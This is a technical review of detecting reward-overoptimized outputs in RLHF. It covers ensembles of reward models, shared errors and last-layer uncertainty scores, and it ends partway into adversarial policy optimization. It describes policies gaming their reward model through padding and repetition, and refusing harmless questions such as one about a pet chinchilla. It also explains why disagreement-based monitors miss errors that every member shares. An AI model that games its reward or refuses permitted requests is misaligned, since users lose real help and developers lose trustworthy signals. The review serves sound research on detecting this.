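# Detecting reward-overoptimized outputs from the internals of reward models and policies

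## Reward overoptimization and the signals a detector can read

Reward overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. The score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. Many papers call this reward hacking, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An overoptimized output is a single response that earns a high score by exploiting an error in the measure. Researchers have proposed several ways to recognise such outputs from the numbers inside the networks, not just from the text.

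### How the training works

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstration responses that people wrote, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. This model answers most questions passably, but good demonstrations are expensive and never cover everything people ask.

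The second stage therefore uses cheaper data. The SFT model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train another network, the proxy reward model, to predict these choices. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra linear layer on top, which turns the network's last internal state into a single number, the reward $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

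$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, as do rewards of 12 and 11, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward of 12 therefore means nothing by itself. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the response the person chose. This loss is 0.31 if the probability is 0.73 and 1.31 if it is 0.27. The loss does not constrain the reward for responses unlike those in the data, and most problems start with such responses.

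In the third stage a copy of the SFT model, now known as the policy, writes responses, the proxy reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

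where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the policy's response and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the SFT model's, and averages this over the policy's responses. A response to which the policy gives probability 0.2 and the SFT model gave 0.02 contributes 2.3 to the average, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that costs 0.23 units of reward. A policy can still drift from the SFT model, but it has to earn enough reward to pay for the drift.

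The procedure is popular because it works. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without this training.

### The curve

The original evidence for what happens when training goes on too long comes from a simulation. Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They defined true quality as this model's score, usually called the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3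 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d)$$

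The first formula is for reinforcement learning. The second is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. The model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Each method has its own $\alpha$, which sets the early gain, and its own $\beta'$, which sets the decline (the prime distinguishes it from the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta'$. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

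A toy case makes the bend easier to see. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a prompt with three possible answers. The starting model gives them probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes 60% true quality with 40% of some spurious feature. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the spurious scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. The rewards are then 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. Hardly anyone would notice, because the starting model almost never produces it, and on the two common answers the reward has the order right. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Lowering $\beta$ lets the optimization run further:

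| KL weight $\beta$ | KL divergence | Share of the worst answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 1.47 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 3.51 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

At first the policy drops the mediocre answer in favour of the good one, and both columns on the right improve. After that, it can gain more reward only by shifting towards the rare answer.

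Not every flawed proxy gives this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong on every response but harmless, because it still ranks them correctly. An error does damage when optimization pushes towards it.

The KL penalty protects against overoptimization less than it appears to. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, in that the policy moved less far along the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues stress a more basic problem, which is that KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved but not in which direction. A policy can pick up a flattering tone with little increase in KL, while a harmless change of style may increase it a lot.

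### Why nobody sees it happen

In a real training run there is no gold reward. Developers have only the proxy reward, which rises whether or not the policy is overoptimizing it, and the KL divergence.

Developers can ask people to judge the outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a final system needs held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts as well as a high reward. But human judgments are expensive, which is why Gao and colleagues used a simulation, and a test of the final system can detect overoptimization only after it has happened. Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model, which helps but does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite work on this iterated form of RLHF in which refitting slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains each round.

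Using a gold reward slightly understates the problem, because a simulated labeller's choices always match the intended preferences. Human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues name this second gap, between labels and intent, as the main thing their set-up leaves out.

### What the outputs look like

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains some of the best examples, taken from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model. When a user who was thinking of getting a pet chinchilla asked for information, the chatbot said it could not fulfil the request, cited human dignity and the rule of law, and urged the user to look after their mental health. The SFT model had described chinchillas. A likely reason is that the preference data contained many harmful requests for which refusal was the right answer.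 Miao and colleagues observe that training on such data tends to make models refuse innocent questions too.

Another user asked whether cars imported from Japan or South Korea are more valuable than other imports. The policy refused again, then wrote at great length about seeking help and support, repeating sentences almost word for word. A policy trained against the same reward model with a KL penalty answered the question.

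Padding is often much less extreme than this. Raters tend to prefer longer responses because length suggests thoroughness. The reward model learns this correlation, and the policy adds restatements, formatting and empty phrases. A reader may find no fault with any single response except its length. Other answers stay fluent and polite but miss what the user asked for. These are harder to catch by rule because no word or format identifies them.

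### What there is to read inside the networks

The reward captures very little of the information in a response. The final layer of the reward model computes it as a weighted sum of the entries of a vector $h$ plus a constant, $r = w \cdot h + b$. Although $h$ may have thousands of entries, the reward is a single number, so very different vectors can give the same reward. For example, with two entries, weights of 1 and 1, and $b = 0$, the vectors (2, 1) and (−6, 9) both score 3. If the vectors for all of the SFT model's responses lie close to (2, 1), the second vector is clearly unusual, but this can't be detected from the score.

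One family of methods uses the reward model's last-layer embedding, $h$, to estimate reward uncertainty, meaning how far a score might be off because the preference data did not determine it. A cruder method, which needs no access to the embeddings, trains several reward models on the same comparisons and checks whether their scores agree. Other researchers change the reward model so that it compresses each response into a short latent vector, of 128 numbers for instance, before scoring it. They train this vector with an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps the information that predicts the human choice and discards the rest, hoping that overoptimized outputs will then be visibly separate from other outputs.

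A detector can also read the policy's hidden states, which are long vectors computed for every token at every layer. It can track a simple property of these vectors, such as how much their size changes across the final layer, or use a classifier that has learned from labelled examples what they look like during reward hacking. Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization, use the human comparisons without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report that overoptimization also occurs with these methods, where a detector can read only the policy's internals.

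Their survey also compares the resources each method needs. It rates the requirements as low for tracking the policy's final layer, moderate for working in the reward model's latent space, and high for monitors that first break the policy's activations down into interpretable features. All of these methods require access to the weights or activations, so they are available to developers but not to outside users who see only text.

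### Single outputs and whole runs

A detector can test for overoptimization in a single response or in a training run. Papers in this area do not keep these two tasks separate, but evidence that a detector works for one is not evidence that it works for the other.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a single measurement for both output-level and run-level detection. They test whether a response lies improbably far from the SFT model's responses and flag it if the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. A developer needs this output-level detection to discard or penalise a particular response. They also track the share of a policy's responses that are flagged over the course of training. This run-level signal is useful for deciding when to stop or which settings to use.

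A detector that is unreliable on single responses can still show whether a run is producing many overoptimized ones. For example, a detector that flags 5% of acceptable responses and 15% of overoptimized ones should not be trusted on a single response. But over 1,000 responses, it raises about 50 flags if none are overoptimized and about 100 if half are, a difference too large to be chance. This run-level signal would still miss a small number of overoptimized responses, since ten among the thousand would raise the count only from about 50 to 51.

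### Outliers and errors

Most of these detectors look for outliers. They measure how far a response's representation is from a reference distribution of normal representations, usually those of the SFT model's responses, and flag the response if the distance exceeds a threshold. In one dimension, the distance can be a number of standard deviations. For example, if an internal quantity averages 10 over SFT responses with a standard deviation of 2, a response at 18 is four standard deviations from the mean, so a detector with a threshold of three flags it. In many dimensions, the equivalent is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference distribution varies in each direction.

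The weakness of this approach is that an outlier is not necessarily bad. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the policy, and a response can be far from anything the SFT model would write because it is better. The SFT responses used as a reference can also be flawed. In the chinchilla example, the SFT model gave its whole description twice, so a detector that treats SFT responses as normal will treat some padding as normal too.

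Papers report a detector's errors with a few standard measures. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the detector flags. Recall is the share of overoptimized outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are overoptimized, and it drops when such outputs are rare, even if the detector has not changed. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen overoptimized output gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. All four measures require outputs that have already been labeled as overoptimized or acceptable. In the *InfoRM* experiments on real preference data, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assigned these labels using a written list of typical symptoms of overoptimization.

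## Disagreement among several reward models

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise that reward, while taking uncertainty about the reward into account. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, but acknowledged that machine learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Reward uncertainty would be useful on those inputs. The simplest way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores for a response differ.

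### Why the scores differ

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights of the layer that outputs the reward and the order of the training data. Even these small differences matter, because many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons.

Suppose a reward model uses only two features, accuracy and length, and in every training comparison the preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. Models with accuracy and length weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all score the preferred response 2 points higher, so they have the same training loss. If the policy then writes a response with five extra units of length and no extra accuracy, the three models raise its reward by 0, 5 and 10. Because the models agree on responses that resemble the training data, a wide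 spread in their scores suggests that a response is unusual.

Real reward models behave similarly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models to judge summaries of forum posts. At the largest size, the models' average accuracy on held-out comparisons was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they often chose different ones, and pairs built on separately pretrained networks agreed only 40% of the time.

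The reward models' scores also need a common zero. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so one member could score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do. This would look like a large disagreement even if the members agreed on how the responses compare. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

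### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

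The mean of the members' scores does not account for disagreement, so a single member that badly overrates a response can still raise the reward. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, so the reward is too high only if every member overrates the response. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores from their mean, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

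Here is how the rules treat three responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
| B | 4.0, 0.5, 3.8, 0.7, 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.436 | 1.282 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.004 | 3.998 |

The mean ranks B above A, but both conservative rules rank A first. Three reward models score B highly and two do not. A detector with a variance threshold of 1, for example, would flag B but not A.

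Now suppose that C is really no better than A, but all five members overrate it by 2. Adding the same error to every score raises the mean without changing the variance, so all three rules rank C first and the detector does not flag it.

The ranking also depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, B's reward is 2.26 and it beats A again. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Some later work instead subtracts the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean.

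### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used the simulation of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators disagree with each other about a quarter of the time or more. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, usually in ensembles of five. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against these models, using either best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt or 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

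With best-of-$n$ and the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). The gold reward never started to fall under the two conservative rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy clearly worse. Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked.

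These results show that ensembles help, but they don't establish that disagreement is the reason, because averaging alone also cancels some errors. Coste and colleagues also report how often each final policy beat one trained or selected with a single reward model, according to the gold model. For best-of-$n$ with noisy labels and the 44-million-parameter proxies, the win rates were indistinguishable, at 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for UWO. Disagreement seems to matter more in PPO. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 56.2% of comparisons and UWO won 63.1%, though the standard deviations were above three percentage points.

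The paper's sample outputs are also less reassuring than its curves. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport was "a major hub". The UWO policy answered that question more tidily, but when asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, it wrote four times in one paragraph that the user could access data quickly and easily. This repetition looks like the padding that ensembles are supposed to prevent.

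In the experiments' one measurement of disagreement, the variance among the members nearly tripled over the run when a policy trained on the mean reward with clean labels. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and rose about 2.5 times. Under UWO with noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. Disagreement therefore grows as a policy exploits the ensemble, which makes it a plausible signal that a run is overoptimizing. But the higher starting point with noisy labels means that a threshold that works for one dataset may be useless for another, since bad labels can make members disagree even about ordinary responses.

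### Errors that every member shares

All of Coste and colleagues' ensemble members started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this matters by pretraining five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data, using different seeds. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could build a pretrain ensemble (five different pretraining seeds) or a finetune ensemble (one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds).

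Members of a finetune ensemble, which share pretraining, were much more alike than models with different pretraining. On the best-of-16 test, two large models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for models with different pretraining. They also shared errors. When one large model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Some of the agreement within a finetune ensemble therefore comes from the shared network and is not independent confirmation.

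In the toy example with accuracy and length, this would mean that pretraining had biased all the members towards one pair of weights. Their spread would then understate the range of weights consistent with the data.

Pretrain ensembles, which were more varied than finetune ensembles, were also better to optimize against. With best-of-64 on the summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected output above the SFT model's output 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for the mean of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation from the pretrain ensemble's mean gave 89.5%, so penalising disagreement did not improve on plain averaging here. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was least common with pretrain ensembles, but it still occurred at the smallest model size.

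The most useful part of the paper for judging disagreement as a detector is its list of five habits that policies picked up even when they trained on a pretrain ensemble:

- A chatbot trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. The share of such answers rose to roughly 50%, while lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data.
- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length.
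- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency with a news article became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Policies trained on the individual reward models drifted the same way, so the reward models agreed that these outputs were good. Their shared error on length probably comes from a bias in the labels. The error on lists is harder to explain, because the raters in this dataset showed no visible preference for them.

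Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failure by citing earlier work on ensembles in general. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be good near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but too low far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into regions where every reward model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction. A detector that relies on disagreement can therefore miss the outputs it is most important to catch.

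Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into mathematics. Write each member's error on a response as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all $J$ members share and $u_j$ is the member's own, independent of the others. The error of the average score and the expected disagreement $D$ (the variance of the scores) are then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

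The second formula does not include the shared error $c$. Adding members reduces the part of the error that disagreement can detect, but it does not reduce $c$. High disagreement can be harmless if it comes from independent errors that averaging removes.

No statistic computed from the ensemble's scores alone can detect an error common to every member. Each score is the response's true quality plus that member's error, so raising the assumed quality and lowering every error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. The same scores could come from a good response that the ensemble scored correctly or a bad one that every member overrated, and distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

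The same paper gives a formula for the effective number of independent members in an ensemble. If the errors of $J$ members have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2. In an audit of real evaluators, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators.

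Correlated errors also make averaging evaluators less effective against search. In best-of-$K$ sampling, if the evaluators' average error $\bar e$ is Gaussian with zero mean for each response, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\log K}$ in expectation. For 32 responses and an error variance of 1 per evaluator, this bound is 2.63 with a single evaluator. Averaging five evaluators lowers it to 1.18 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.04 if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

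An ensemble can be overoptimized even when its members come from different developers and so might be expected to share fewer errors than copies that differ only in their random seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. They were language models prompted to judge solutions, not trained reward models, and the reward was their average log-probability of answering "Yes". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment does not prove that all four shared an error, because a large error by one member can also raise the average, and one of the evaluators was the model being trained.

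### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take five times the memory of one, and a pretrain ensemble also requires pretraining five networks, which few developers can afford. Most designs that use less memory and compute share one pretrained network and vary only a small added part. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, lists ensembles of linear output layers, small neural networks that replace the linear layer, and low-rank adapters.

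Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$. Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own $B$ and $A$. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five members this way, with trainable parameters equal to only 1.25% of the full network's 7 billion, but found that the members were too similar for the spread of their scores to be very informative. Finetune ensembles have the same problem, and sharing nearly all the weights probably makes it worse.

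Their solution was to reward diversity during training. They stacked the members' $A$ matrices vertically and encouraged a high nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, relative to the matrix's overall size. For example, if two members both have the single row (1, 0), the singular values are 1.41 and 0, which sum to 1.41. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the sum is 2, although the overall size is the same. This training term therefore pushes members to adapt the network in different directions.

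On human preference data, accuracy rose from 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model to 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. In a summarization experiment with a gold reward model, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean still overoptimized significantly. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward, the decline in gold reward disappeared. They warn that the penalty can also discourage good but unusual responses.

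The choice among lightweight ensemble designs seems to matter. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different kind of reward model, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear layers. This is plausible because members that differ only in the last layer receive the same embedding and can only weight it differently. But the experiments in *RewardUQ* suggest that model size and the choice of starting network affect performance most. *RewardUQ* also suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from a network already tuned for reward modeling, not a generic pretrained one.

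### Disagreement as a detector

Most of this evidence concerns whether ensembles improve training. Researchers have done much less to test whether disagreement identifies overoptimized outputs. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's actual error. Asking people to label the comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than asking them to label random ones.

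Zhai and colleagues came closer to testing detection by plotting uncertainty against the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model during training. The ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply before the divergence reached 50, while the policy was still producing good summaries, so it could hardly separate these from the overoptimized ones that came between 50 and 100. The diverse ensemble did better, with uncertainty that rose gradually through the whole range, but a developer can already measure KL divergence without an ensemble. The ensemble adds information only if its uncertainty separates good from bad outputs at the same divergence, and the plot does not show whether it does.

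More recent tests mostly use ordinary preference data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares several uncertainty estimates, including ensembles of separately trained networks, on three preference datasets. It keeps the responses with the lowest uncertainty and measures how accurate their predicted rewards are. The existing methods generally did better than random selection, though not consistently across datasets and measures. This is some evidence that greater disagreement goes with greater error on ordinary responses. Errors are harder to detect this way when a policy has optimized its responses against the ensemble, for the reasons Eisenstein and colleagues gave.

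Afrin and Shihab's audit applies a little selection pressure. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K test problems, and various rules used the scores of five evaluators to pick one answer per problem. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 problems and the rule that penalised disagreement did so for 13, which is not a meaningful difference. Both numbers are low partly because the small model solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

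A proper test of ensemble disagreement would report its recall and false positive rate on a policy's outputs. Such figures are hard to find, partly because good labels are hard to get. On GSM8K a program can check the answer, but for open-ended prompts researchers usually use another reward model as the standard. Afrin and Shihab found that the rank correlation between two such models' scores, with the models drawn from different families, was 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on the open-ended prompts.

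## Uncertainty read from one reward model's last layer

Ensembles need a lot of compute because each member has to score every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates reward uncertainty from the last-layer embedding of a single reward model. The method works on any trained reward model without retraining.

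### From uncertain weights to an uncertain reward

Apart from a constant, the reward is $r = w \cdot h$. Pretraining on huge amounts of text shapes the embedding $h$, but the weights $w$ come only from the preference data. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the embedding as reliable and attribute the uncertainty to the weights. If $\hat w$ are the learned weights and $w^*$ are weights that would give the true reward, the error on a response is $(w^* - \hat w)\cdot h$.

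Nobody knows $w^*$, but the preference data limit how far it can plausibly be from $\hat w$. The limit is tight in directions where the data contain many large embeddings and loose elsewhere. The method summarises this coverage in a matrix:

$$M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{y \in \{y_i^{c},\, y_i^{r}\}} h(x_i,y)\,h(x_i,y)^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the chosen response $y_i^c$ and the rejected response $y_i^r$ in each of the $N$ comparisons. Each response adds to $M_D$ in the direction of its embedding. The term $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, ensures that $M_D$ is invertible even if the data miss some directions entirely.

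The next step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which splits the error into two factors:

$$\big|(w^*-\hat w)\cdot h\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(w^*-\hat w)^{\top} M_D\,(w^*-\hat w)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{h^{\top} M_D^{-1} h}$$

The first factor is the distance between the two sets of weights, with errors in well-covered directions counting for more. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is at most some number $b$ with probability $1-\delta$, which gives their main result:

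$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{h^{\top} M_D^{-1} h} + \text{const}$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty score. More confidence that the bound holds (a smaller $\delta$) requires a larger $b$. The constant covers error from the embedding, and the method drops it when comparing responses. The score resembles a Mahalanobis distance, but it is measured from zero instead of the mean, and its reference distribution is the preference data instead of the SFT model's responses.

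A developer can invert $M_D$ once, before reinforcement learning begins. Scoring a response then takes about $d^2$ multiplications for an embedding with $d$ entries. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, that is about 17 million multiplications, compared with the billions the model needs to process one token.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have two entries, and the data contain 50 comparisons, each with the chosen response at (1, 0) and the rejected one at (−1, 0). With $\lambda = 1$, the matrix $M_D$ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The comparisons show that the first weight should be positive, so let it be 1. They provide no information about the second weight because the second entry is always zero, so suppose that weight kept its random starting value of 0.5.

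A new response at (2, 0) gets a reward of 2 and, with $b = 1$, an uncertainty of $\sqrt{4/101} = 0.20$. A response at (1, 3) gets a higher reward, 2.5, but its uncertainty is $\sqrt{1/101 + 9} = 3.00$. If the second weight should have been −0.5, its true reward is −0.5.

The formula can give a lower uncertainty even when the data contain no information about one of the weights. Suppose the second entry in the example is changed to 1 in every training response, so that the chosen responses are at (1, 1) and the rejected ones at (−1, 1). The second entry then cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the data still contain no information about its weight. But both diagonal entries of $M_D$ are now 101, and the uncertainty at (1, 3) falls to 0.31.

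Zhang and colleagues' version can understate the uncertainty about any feature that the two responses in a training pair usually share. A matrix built from the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings would avoid this. In the changed example, its diagonal entries are 201 and 1, and the uncertainty at (1, 3) stays at 3.00. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses these differences in its Bayesian treatment of the last layer.

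### Tests against a gold reward

To test the score, Zhang and colleagues simulated human preferences with 13-billion-parameter gold reward models, and used a policy and a proxy reward model of 7 billion parameters each. They used dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and posts from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They mislabelled 30% of the comparisons and removed the KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimization. They logged the policy's responses every 10 PPO steps and compared the uncertainty with the absolute gap between gold and proxy rewards.

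The uncertainty generally rose as the two rewards parted. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the conference version of the paper, give the correlations:

| Source of the uncertainty | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
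| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The single model therefore did at least as well as an ensemble three times its size. The ensemble of small models is the fairer comparison on compute, and on the summaries its uncertainty tended to fall as the gap grew. Enlarging it to five members did not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that the small models had learned the preferences poorly. The last-layer score also worked when they repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy and reward model.

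These correlations are impressive, but they are stronger evidence about runs than about single outputs. As in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the KL divergence might be almost as good a signal. The bound also applies in both directions. A response can have high uncertainty because the proxy underrates it, and a detector based on this score would flag it too.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that estimated uncertainty from a response's similarity to 2,000 sampled training embeddings. On the summaries, this method gave a false alarm. Its uncertainty rose significantly between steps 100 and 500, when the gold and proxy rewards were still close. The score based on $M_D$ did not rise significantly over those steps.

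A correlation also doesn't give a threshold. *RewardUQ* uses a measure closer to an error rate. It puts an interval around each reward, calls a comparison confident if the two intervals do not overlap, and counts how often the model is confident and wrong. In the two-dimensional example, the intervals 1.8 to 2.2 and −0.5 to 5.5 overlap, so the model would not be confident that the second response is better. This measure requires labelled comparisons, and it would be most informative about overoptimization if the responses came from a policy trained against the reward model.

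### Adversarial policy optimization

The obvious way to use the score is to subtract it from each response's reward, as ensemble methods do with the variance. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which applies the uncertainty to the policy as a whole. The policy maximises its average reward under the worst weights in the confidence region:

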